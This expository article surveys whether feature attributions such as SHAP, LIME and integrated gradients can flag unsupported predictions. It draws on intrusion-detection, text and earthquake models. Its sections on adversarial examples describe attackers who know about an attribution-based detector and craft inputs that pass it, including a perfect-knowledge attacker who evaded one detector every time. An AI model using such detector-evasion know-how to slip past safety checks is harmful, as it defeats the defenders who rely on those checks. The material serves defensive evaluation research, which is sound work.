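# Using feature attributions to detect unsupported predictions, and how such checks fare against adaptive adversaries

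## Attributions, support and adversaries: the background

A network intrusion detection system reads records of network traffic and labels each connection harmless or malicious. Many of these systems are machine-learning models, which learn their rules from labelled examples. *L-XAIDS* (2025), a project on explaining such systems, examined a single packet from UNSW-NB15, a public collection of recorded traffic. The system put the probability of an attack at zero. LIME, a technique that estimates which parts of an input drove a model's output, gave the largest weight to the packet's time-to-live (TTL) field and counted it as a sign of normal traffic.

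A packet's TTL (time to live) is a counter set by the sender's operating system, commonly to 64 on Linux and Mac machines and 128 on Windows, and each hop across the network lowers it by one. As Atif and Ali explain in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), the value on arrival depends on what kind of machine sent the packet and how far away it was, not on what the packet is for. In the UNSW-NB15 dataset, different machines generated the harmless and the malicious traffic, so a filter can score very well by recognising the machine. A packet that such a filter flags as malicious may still be harmless, and the problem is how to show that the verdict had no support.

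A good test score doesn't show that a filter will work on another network. Atif and Ali trained a filter on one network's traffic, leaving out TTL, and measured its F1, a score between 0 and 1 that drops if a filter misses attacks or raises false alarms. The filter scored 0.997 on held-back traffic from the same network but missed about 97% of attacks on a second network. Removing seven more suspect features changed the score on the original network by less than 0.001. On the second network, it cut the missed attacks to 13%, though the filter also flagged 27% of the harmless connections.

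Attributions can do better when combined with domain knowledge. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), which describes a platform for collecting network data, applied LIME and a related method, SHAP, to 100 randomly chosen connections, and TTL came out as the most important feature in all 100. The researchers then inspected their campus network and found that almost every machine producing harmless traffic had the same TTL. The attributions helped them identify which feature to investigate, but they relied on their knowledge of how networks work to recognize that TTL was a poor basis for a verdict.

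An attribution check automates this kind of inspection by computing an attribution for a prediction and flagging the prediction if the attribution looks wrong. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, built one for networks of connected devices. They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its inputs and rebuild them, on attributions from unaltered traffic. A large error in rebuilding a new attribution suggests that it is unlike the ones the autoencoder learned from, so the check flags the connection when the error passes a threshold, such as the 95th or 99th percentile of errors on clean traffic. A fallback (another model, a fixed rule, a person, or no answer) then has to handle the case. Because such a check detects unusual attributions, it can miss bad ones that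 are common in clean traffic. For example, if a filter relied on TTL for all of its clean traffic, the check would treat that reliance as normal.

### How attributions get their numbers

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, showing how much each feature contributed to one prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information, such as an all-black picture for an image classifier. Each contribution is measured as a difference from the baseline, so the choice of baseline affects the attribution.

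Many attribution methods remove features and measure how the output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 existing methods work this way. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results as one number per feature. Most models cannot run with part of the input missing, so the analyst needs a rule, called the value function, that gives the model's output $v(S)$ when only the features in the set $S$ are treated as known.

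The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is a feature's average marginal contribution to the output over all orders in which features can be added. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the formula, which in this notation is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

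Here $F$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The term in brackets is what feature $i$ adds once the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose a filter has two features, packet count and TTL, and outputs the probability that a connection is harmless. With neither feature known the output is 0.1. It is 0.3 with packet count alone, 0.5 with TTL alone and 0.9 with both. Two features allow two orders, so each order gets a weight of one half:

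| Order of adding | Packet count adds | TTL adds |
|---|---|---|
| Packet count, then TTL | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| TTL, then packet count | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The two values sum to 0.8, the difference between the prediction with every feature known (0.9) and the prediction with none known (0.1). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values combine it with two other properties: a missing feature gets an attribution of zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

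Leave-one-out is a simpler method that removes one feature at a time from the full input and records the drop in output. In the example, packet count gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and TTL gets 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. These sum to 1.0, which is 0.2 too much, because leave-one-out double-counts the 0.2 of output that appears only when both features are present. The Shapley value splits that 0.2 evenly between the two features.

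SHAP is a family of methods and software that estimate Shapley values for model predictions. Its value function is the model's expected output given the known features. SHAP software often fills in the unknown features from background data, a set of reference inputs, and the choice of value function can change the attributions a good deal. Most models require estimation because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature. The 38 features that Atif and Ali started from have about 275 billion subsets.

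LIME makes many random variants of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The slopes of the linear model are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of regression returns Shapley values with one particular choice of weights, and Kernel SHAP uses this method.

Integrated gradients computes the gradient of the model's output at points along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes. For each feature, the method averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the feature's change from baseline to input. The attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline.

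These methods can disagree even on a trivial function. Sundararajan and colleagues take a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the feature with value 1, since that feature is the smaller all along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values give each feature half the credit, because neither raises the output until the other is in place. They concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Attribution methods also disagree on real filters. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) compared LIME and SHAP on one neural network and one malicious connection. SHAP ranked the connection's minimum TTL 10th among the features, and LIME ranked it 31st. A check based on whether minimum TTL ranks near the top could flag this connection or pass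 it, depending on whether it used SHAP or LIME.

### Three meanings of "unsupported"

A prediction lacks data support if the training set has no examples similar to the input. A tutorial in *SoK* (2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in computer security, gives a clear case. SHAP showed that a botnet detector relied strongly on each connection's start time, recorded as Unix time, a running count of seconds. This count only increases, so every new connection has a start time far from any in the training set.

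A traffic filter can fail on networks it wasn't trained on. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small filters that reached an F1 of about 0.97 on their own network. The same filters scored between 0.18 and 0.28 on a second network and between 0.09 and 0.13 on a third. Their features were so coarse that at most 1,024 distinct inputs were possible, so many connections on the new networks probably matched a training example exactly, but a match no longer meant the same thing. The decision tree's top feature by SHAP, the lack of a destination port, occurred in 40.5% of attack traffic in training and in less than 0.5% of attack traffic on either new network. A test of similarity to training data compares only the features that someone chose to record, so it can't detect differences that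 those features don't capture.

A prediction has rule support when it agrees with what should decide the case according to domain knowledge. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier therefore had plenty of data linking the word to atheism, but no one who knows either subject would accept the word as a reason for the prediction.

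Domain rules can also apply to the input itself. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, list several for traffic records. For instance, TCP-only flags must be zero under any other protocol, and a connection's largest packet cannot be smaller than its average packet. The researchers rightly distinguish following these rules from resembling real data, because a record can satisfy every rule and still be a combination that no real traffic contains.

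A language model's statement has source support if the text given to the model backs it up. *CyberCane* (2026), a system for detecting phishing emails, fixes its verdict, has a language model write an explanation, and then checks each claim in the explanation against stored evidence. An earlier checker that looked for keywords accepted all five invented claims about similarity. The evidence-based checker accepted none of the wrong explanations and all nine of the faithful ones. These samples are tiny, but the keyword checker's failure shows that a claim can use the right vocabulary and still be made up.

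Source support is easy to confuse with dependence on the source. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tests dependence by checking whether the verdict stays the same when the model is given only the passages it cited, and whether it changes when those passages are deleted. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) uses "support" to mean something similar, that the same classifier still assigns the same label when given only the quoted evidence. The paper describes this measure as a proxy for self-consistency, which is fair because a model can depend entirely on a passage it has misread.

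A prediction can have any kind of support and still be wrong. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports on 1,611 covert beacons, signals disguised as the routine lookups that turn web names into addresses, among about 1.07 million harmless connections. Once the researchers removed features that identify the device, all four types of model they tried missed every beacon. The beacons had the usual packet sizes and durations of such lookups, so the incorrect prediction "harmless" was supported by many similar examples and broke no obvious rule. A better check on the prediction would hardly have helped, because the record of a single connection lacked the information needed to identify a beacon. The paper's remedy is to follow many connections over time.

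### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model misjudges it. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, state this for an input $x$ with correct label $c$ and a classifier $f$. The altered input is $x' = x + \delta$, and it must satisfy

$$f(x')\neq c \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|<\epsilon$$

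where $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. For images, researchers choose $\epsilon$ so that a person cannot see the change. Network records have no such natural limit, so an experimenter has to decide what counts as slight and which changes real traffic would permit. Atif and Ali simulated an attacker who knew what the average harmless connection looked like and wanted malicious ones to pass. Shifting the malicious records a fifth of the way towards that average cut the share their tree-based filter caught from 99.9% to 45%.

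Fidel and colleagues reason that a small adversarial change cannot do much to the robust features of an input, such as the wheels of a car in a photograph, so it has to work through fragile ones, faint patterns that happen to predict the label. The attribution should then show an unusual mixture of the two, which would help detect the attack. This hypothesis concerns attacks that aim only at the model's label. An attacker can also try to manipulate the attribution. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys attacks that slightly change the input to alter the explanation while leaving the prediction the same.

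How well a check withstands attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows about it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the check and attacks only the model. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of check and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained check nor its exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the check's internal parameters. An adaptive adversary knows of the check and designs the attack to pass it as well as to fool the model, so the term covers both limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attackers.

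An attacker can know the model without knowing about the detector. Sharma and colleagues give their attacker full access to the intrusion filter, known as a white-box attack, but they use standard attacks aimed only at the filter, so the attacker is at the zero-knowledge level for the attribution check. Detectors can perform much worse against attackers who know about them. One detector that Carlini and Wagner tested caught 98% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it, but a fully informed attacker got past it every time. *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on transferring detectors between neural networks, accordingly treats detector-aware attacks as a necessary part of any evaluation.

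### Measuring a detector

Two rates describe a check at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of bad inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. If a check flags 16 of 20 bad inputs and 5 of 100 ordinary ones, its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 5%. Neither figure means much alone, since a check that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%. Carlini and Wagner found that two detectors could catch 70% of altered colour photographs only by also flagging 40% of the unaltered ones, even when the attacker did not know about the detectors.

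Lowering the threshold catches more bad inputs but can also flag more ordinary ones. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds as the chance that a detector scores a random bad input above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three bad inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two ordinary ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The bad input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A threshold of 0.55 catches two of the three bad inputs with no false alarms, while a threshold of 0.3 catches all three but also flags one of the two ordinary inputs. Fidel and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.97 for their attribution-based detector on images. That is high, but a user still has to choose a threshold and accept the detection and false-alarm rates that come with it.

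The rates can also shift after the user has chosen a threshold. *Antares-Smaug* (2026), a study of defences for text models, tested a variant of leave-one-out that drops one sentence at a time, with the threshold set to give a 5% false positive rate on familiar material. In one test on an unfamiliar domain, the false positive rate was 14%, and the check caught 27% of one group of successful attacks and 20% of another.

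## Deciding what an attribution check can detect

Shapley values always add up to the model's output minus its baseline, the output with no features known. In the earlier two-feature filter, this would hold even if the filter had mistaken an attack for harmless traffic. Since the values add up whether or not a prediction is supported, an attribution check has to look for something odd in how the total splits between the features.

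### What an attribution adds to the input

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) treats a feature attribution as a statistic of a function. The calculation takes a model, a data distribution and one input, and returns a short list of numbers. In a working check, the model and the background data stay fixed, so only the input changes between predictions. Two connections with identical records therefore get identical attributions, apart from estimation error, even if one is harmless and the other is an attack. With features as coarse as those in Hakim and colleagues' filters, a check could distinguish at most 1,024 cases.

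An attribution therefore contains nothing that an analyst couldn't work out from the input and the model, but it can make a pattern easier to find. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features, each following a bell curve centred on zero. In the training data the features are independent, and the model has to predict their product. In the new data they have a correlation of 0.2, but each feature's own distribution is unchanged. With 50,000 samples from each dataset, a standard test for differences between distributions found no change in either feature (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the SHAP values of a tree-based model found a difference, with p-values below $10^{-147}$.

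If a model has learned the product exactly, its expected output given one feature is zero, because the other feature averages zero. The output becomes $x_1x_2$ only when both features are known, so each feature gets a Shapley value of $x_1x_2/2$. That value averages zero in the training data and 0.1 in the new data.

Measuring the correlation directly would also have revealed the change, since a correlation of 0.2 in 50,000 samples is about 45 standard errors from zero. The SHAP values only removed the need to guess that the correlation was worth measuring. The test also compared two large datasets, which is much easier than judging a single input.

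### The linear case

The link between inputs and attributions is simplest in a linear model, $f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i x_i$. Filling in an unknown feature from background data then amounts to replacing it with its mean, $\mu_i$. When feature $i$ becomes known, the output changes by $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, whichever other features are already known. Every order of adding the features gives the same answer, so the Shapley value is

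$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the same formula, in which each attribution is the feature's deviation from its mean times its weight. A detector that uses attributions is therefore using shifted and rescaled inputs. If a feature has a weight of 3, flagging attributions beyond ±9 is the same as flagging values more than 3 units from the mean.

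The rescaling affects some detectors. An autoencoder's reconstruction error usually counts large numbers more heavily, so training it on attributions gives more influence to features with large weights. A feature with zero weight drops out altogether. Mougan and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a change in a feature that the model ignores then causes no false alarm. But if the only sign that a connection comes from an unfamiliar network is in an ignored feature, the attributions contain no trace of it. Whether an ignored feature gets zero attribution also depends on the value function. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* guarantees this only for the variant that fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones.

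A check that sets a separate limit on each attribution can miss an abnormal combination. Suppose packet count and byte count have a correlation of 0.9 in ordinary traffic, and a linear filter gives them weights of 3 and 1. The table compares two connections, with each feature measured in standard deviations from its mean.

| | Many packets, many bytes | Many packets, few bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (2, 2) | (2, −2) |
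| Attributions | (6, 2) | (6, −2) |
| Each within three standard deviations? | Yes | Yes |
| Squared distance from the mean, allowing for correlation | 4.2 | 80 |

The last row uses the Mahalanobis distance, which for two standardised features $z_1$ and $z_2$ with correlation $\rho$ is

$$d^2=\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

If the features are jointly normal, about one in eight ordinary connections is at least as far from the center as the first connection, and almost none is as far as the second. The distance is the same whether computed from the attributions or the inputs, because dividing by the standard deviations cancels the weights. A joint test therefore catches the second connection, but in a linear model it would work equally well on the inputs alone.

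Attributions reveal more than the model's output alone. Two inputs with different outputs must have different attributions, since the attributions sum to the output minus a fixed baseline, but two inputs with the same output can also have different attributions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that adds two features. In its training data, the first feature lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. If the two ranges swap, the distribution of outputs stays the same, so an operator who watched only the outputs would miss the swap. The inputs (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) both give an output of 2, but their attributions are (0, 0) and (1, −1).

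### A plausible explanation for a prediction that breaks a rule

A prediction lacks rule support when it contradicts what experts know, which can happen even when the input looks ordinary. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) examines models that predict a type of earthquake damage called lateral spreading, the permanent sideways movement of ground towards an open edge, such as a riverbank, when shaking liquefies the soil. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, 42% of which spread. Each site has four features: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest open edge, slope, and peak ground acceleration, which measures the strength of the shaking. The main model, an XGBoost model that adds up the outputs of 100 decision trees, classified 82.5% of held-out sites correctly.

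Kumar wrote four physical specifications that a model of these sites should meet:

- It should not predict spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m.
- Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk.
- It should not predict spreading more than 2.5 km from an open edge when the shaking is below 0.35 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity).
- It should not predict spreading under those same conditions when the ground is also almost flat.

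The XGBoost model broke all four. In one case the groundwater was 5.65 m deep, which should have ruled out spreading, but the model put the probability of spreading at 91%. Its output was 2.31 in log-odds, where zero means 50%, and SHAP attributed +1.67 to distance, +0.61 to shaking, +0.52 to slope and only −0.12 to groundwater depth. An engineer could easily accept this as a site with strong shaking and a steep slope, not far from an open edge.

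These numbers contain no error. With a baseline of about −0.37, they add up to the model's output, and groundwater depth has the right sign, since it lowers the predicted risk. But it lowers the risk far too little. With the other contributions unchanged, its contribution would have to be about −2.43 to bring the prediction down to 50%, and no attribution method can supply that figure. As Kumar puts it, SHAP "decomposes predictions, not validates them". A check could catch this case if someone gave it the 5 m rule, but then it could compare the depth and the prediction with the rule directly, without using the attribution.

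SHAP was more useful across many sites than for one site at a time. A plot of the SHAP values for shaking falls sharply between 0.42 and 0.52 g, even though stronger shaking should have raised the risk. Kumar notes that each site's explanation would have looked reasonable on its own.

Formal verification tests the rule itself over every input in a chosen range. Kumar converted the trees into nested if-then statements and gave them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver looks for an input that meets the rule's condition but gets the forbidden prediction. In Kumar's example of two small trees, the first can output only −0.1 or 0.05 when groundwater is deeper than 5 m, depending on the shaking. The second outputs 0.2 within 1 km of an open edge and −0.3 further away. The sum 0.05 + 0.2 is above zero, so the model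 can predict spreading even when groundwater is that deep, and the solver returns an input for which it does. If every possible sum had been zero or less, the solver would have proved that the rule always holds.

Ordinary testing can easily miss such cases. Kumar evaluated the XGBoost model on a grid of 1.6 billion inputs and found no violation of the rule about distance and weak shaking. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds, in a region narrower than the grid spacing.

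Verification is also limited to the rules that someone has written down, and the thresholds here are specific to Christchurch. A proof covers only the model's behavior, so a model could satisfy every rule and still be wrong about a particular site. Enforcing the rules also reduced accuracy. The most compliant model that Kumar tested met three of the four specifications and was only 67.2% accurate.

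### Whether SHAP identifies the features that matter

In Kumar's example SHAP described the model correctly, and the model was at fault. Joao Marques-Silva, a computer scientist who works on logic-based explanations, and several co-authors make a more basic objection. They argue that SHAP can give credit to features that had no bearing on a prediction and none to the feature that settled it. The simplest case comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. With one choice of numbers, their two-feature model is:

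| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Feature 1 alone determines this, since the output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. SHAP uses average outputs, which are 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with feature 1 known, 1.25 with feature 2 known and 1 with both known. Feature 1 adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is zero. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. If feature 1 were TTL, a check that flags large TTL attributions would pass this prediction, even though TTL alone determined it.

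In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) give the example of a decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a college student will take up. The tree predicts one activity for every honours student. For an honours student from a city who studies science, the SHAP values are 0 for honours status, 0.08 for the urban home and −0.5 for the field of study. The researchers then change the tree's predictions for arts students who are not honours students, from 4 and 7 activities to 2 and 3. Honours status now ranks first for the science student, although the tree's predictions for honours students have not changed.

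The researchers call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. They checked SHAP against this definition on every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature could get a nonzero score in more than 99% of these functions, but the highest score in only 1.9%. Létoffé and colleagues later built similar examples with continuous and smooth models, so the problem isn't limited to small functions of yes-or-no features.

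How damaging this is depends on what the user wants to know. Relevance concerns what guarantees an output, while a Shapley value measures how far a feature moves the output from its average. The SHAP value of zero in the two-feature example is correct, because two real effects cancel. But a person reviewing an alert would naturally read SHAP values as a list of what decided the case, and the examples show that this reading can be completely wrong.

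Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, propose a repair that keeps the Shapley formula and replaces the value function. The new function is

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the values of the features in } S \text{ guarantee the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the two-feature example, $v$ is 1 for any set that contains feature 1 and 0 for the others. Feature 1 therefore scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. An irrelevant feature always scores 0, because adding it to a set never creates a guarantee.

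Exact scores of this kind are hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no one knows a fast general method. Any score that gives zero to exactly the irrelevant features is at least as hard to compute. Marques-Silva and colleagues' software, nuSHAP, avoids this difficulty by checking guarantees against a sample of inputs. A set of features passes if no sampled input has the same values for those features but a different prediction. This is fast, but with many features and a small sample, a set can pass simply because no sampled input matches its values.

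The researchers measured the overlap between the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 on a dataset with four features, 0.05 on one with 85 features, and zero on images of handwritten digits. They take this as evidence that SHAP's rankings mislead in practice. The results show that the two methods usually disagree on larger problems, but because the researchers judged SHAP against their own score, the results can't show which ranking would serve a user better.

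The repaired scores also can't show on their own whether a prediction is supported. They add up to 1 for every prediction, sound or baseless, because all the features together always guarantee the prediction and an empty set never does. The scores could show that TTL determined a verdict, but it would still take someone who understands networks to recognize that it shouldn't have.

### What a detector needs from an attribution

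A detector can work even if its attributions don't measure importance, as long as they differ reliably between supported and unsupported predictions. Bordt and colleagues similarly hold that an attribution is a statistic whether or not it has a clear meaning, and that its usefulness for any task has to be established separately. The science student's SHAP values are a poor explanation, but they are the same every time, so a detector could learn that they are normal for such students.

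Users can count a detector's errors on labelled cases, which gives it a stronger defence than the usual appeal to SHAP's popularity. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) quotes a defence that cites SHAP's record of use and more than 34,000 citations, and rightly answers that popularity cannot establish rigour. Fidel and colleagues' AUC of about 0.97 is evidence from labelled cases, but it applies to the model and attacks they tested. A different kind of bad case might not change the attributions in a detectable way.

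A good detection rate doesn't justify reading a flagged attribution as a diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an attribution can reveal how a model behaves near an input, such as whether a small change in one feature would change the output. It treats this as a detection problem with true and false positive rates. Its theorem covers methods that meet two conditions, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The attributions must sum to the output minus the baseline, and if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the method must treat each function separately. For any reasonably flexible class of models, such as neural networks, a test based on these attributions has a worst-case true positive rate no higher than its worst-case false positive rate, so in the worst case it does no better than guessing.

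The proof relies on these attributions depending on the model's behaviour far from the input. With a single feature, the Shapley value is the model's output minus its average output. A model that is flat around the input and one that is steep there will have identical attributions if they have the same output at the input and the same average output. The theorem does not apply to linear models because their behaviour in one place determines their behaviour everywhere else.

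A worst-case result might not matter for models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on neural networks. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing at detecting whether the output was sensitive to a feature. Simpler methods, including LIME and plain gradients, could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

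An attribution check faces an easier problem because it compares inputs on one fixed model. The theorem doesn't rule out good performance there. But it is a reason to test the check again whenever the model is retrained, because two models can behave identically around an input and still give it different attributions. A security team that wants to know whether a flagged verdict depends on TTL can use the more direct method that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is to query the model repeatedly. The team would change only the TTL and see whether the verdict changes.

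What a check can reveal depends on the kind of support in doubt:

| Kind of support | What an attribution check can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Data support | An unusual combination of contributions from features that the model uses | Unusual values in features that the model ignores; differences that no feature records |
| Rule support | Large contributions from features that experts reject, especially across many predictions | Whether a prediction obeys a rule that nobody gave the check; reliance on a feature whose effects cancel |
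| Source support | Which passages moved the model's output | Whether those passages back up the statement |

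## Computing attributions steady enough to test

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, computed SHAP values five times for one loan applicant with the same trained model. The model predicted a 94% probability of bad credit risk. The applicant's number of existing credits ranked second among the features in one run and eleventh in another, and no feature reached the top three in more than three of the five runs. A check based on the top three features could have flagged the prediction in one run and passed it in another.

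Four settings can change an attribution even when the model and the input stay the same. The value function and the background data define what the attribution measures. The number of samples and the random seed affect how close an estimate comes to that quantity. The background data also add noise when analysts draw a new random sample of them for each run, as many do.

### Two ways to fill in unknown features

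The marginal value function keeps the known features and takes the rest from a random background row, whether or not the two fit together:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ holds the input's values for the features in $S$, $\bar S$ is the set of all other features, and $x'$ is a background row. The conditional value function averages the model's output only over inputs that share the known values:

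$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region where real data lie. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

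We return to the two connections from the linear example, whose standardised packet and byte counts have a correlation of 0.9, and assume that these counts are jointly normal. The filter now outputs only the packet count, so it ignores the byte count.

| | Many packets, many bytes: (2, 2) | Many packets, few bytes: (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal attributions | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Conditional attributions | (1.1, 0.9) | (2.9, −0.9) |

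For the first connection, someone who knows only the byte count would expect a packet count of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Byte count therefore adds 1.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 0.9. Packet count adds 2 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, for an average of 1.1.

The second connection is the abnormal one, but its marginal attributions are identical to those of the first, so no detector that uses them could tell the two apart. The conditional attributions differ, but they also assign credit to byte count even though it cannot affect the output. A reviewer could easily misread this as evidence that the model relies on byte count.

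Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, yet it received conditional credit because it is correlated with features the model used.

They argue that the choice between marginal and conditional attributions depends on the purpose. In a model of loan defaults, changing the features with the highest marginal attributions lowered the predicted risk much faster than changing those with the highest conditional attributions. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined a drug response, conditional attributions identified more of those 40 genes than marginal ones did. By the same reasoning, a check for reliance on TTL should use marginal attributions, while a check for unusual combinations of features may do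 better with conditional ones.

### What goes wrong when features are filled in independently

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested both value functions on synthetic data with known correct explanations. Each dataset had 10,000 points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. A model trained to find outliers classified every point correctly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five largest attributions. Marginal attributions failed this test for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional attributions failed far less often.

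The marginal method was itself creating outliers. About half the background rows come from the opposite hidden value, so filling in features from them often produces a mixture of 0s and 1s. The model then classifies the result as an outlier even when none of the five abnormal features is among the known ones. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives a similar example with images, in which a classifier tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. If the analyst fills in unknown pixels with black, the explanation for a real dog may largely reflect this tendency.

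Frye and colleagues also averaged attributions over whole datasets, which should show how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy. They trained a neural network to estimate the age of abalone, a shellfish, mostly from closely related weights and lengths. The marginal calculation gave one feature a large negative share, as if the model would be more accurate without it, while the conditional shares were all positive.

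These experiments assess explanations rather than detectors, and a detector could still work with marginal attributions that rank the wrong feature first. But such attributions depend on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur, and a dishonest developer can exploit that when training the model.

### The cost of each value function

A marginal attribution requires one model evaluation for each pairing of a feature subset with a background row. With 1,024 subsets and 100 rows, that is about 100,000 evaluations per input. At those settings, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 inputs, or roughly ten seconds each. Special algorithms for decision trees are much faster.

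Conditional attributions are harder to compute because few training rows, if any, share an input's exact values. Frye and colleagues could average over matching rows in one dataset only because it had just ten yes-or-no features. Even for a linear model with normally distributed features, the one-off computation in Chen and colleagues' exact method more than doubles with each added feature.

For larger problems, Frye and colleagues trained one of two kinds of second model. The first is a generative model that learns to produce plausible values for the unknown features, and an analyst can reuse it for any model trained on the same data. The second is a network that takes an input with some features hidden and learns to predict the original model's output on the full input. The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the average output given the visible features, which is $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$.

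The second approach was more accurate on all four datasets and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations, but it requires retraining whenever the original model changes. On handwritten digits, its mean squared error in predicting the full output was 0.012, compared with 0.026 for the generative model and 0.045 for marginal filling.

Sarpong and Commey warn that the extra model needs validation too. This is especially important for a detector, because the extra model has the least training data for the unusual cases the detector is supposed to flag.

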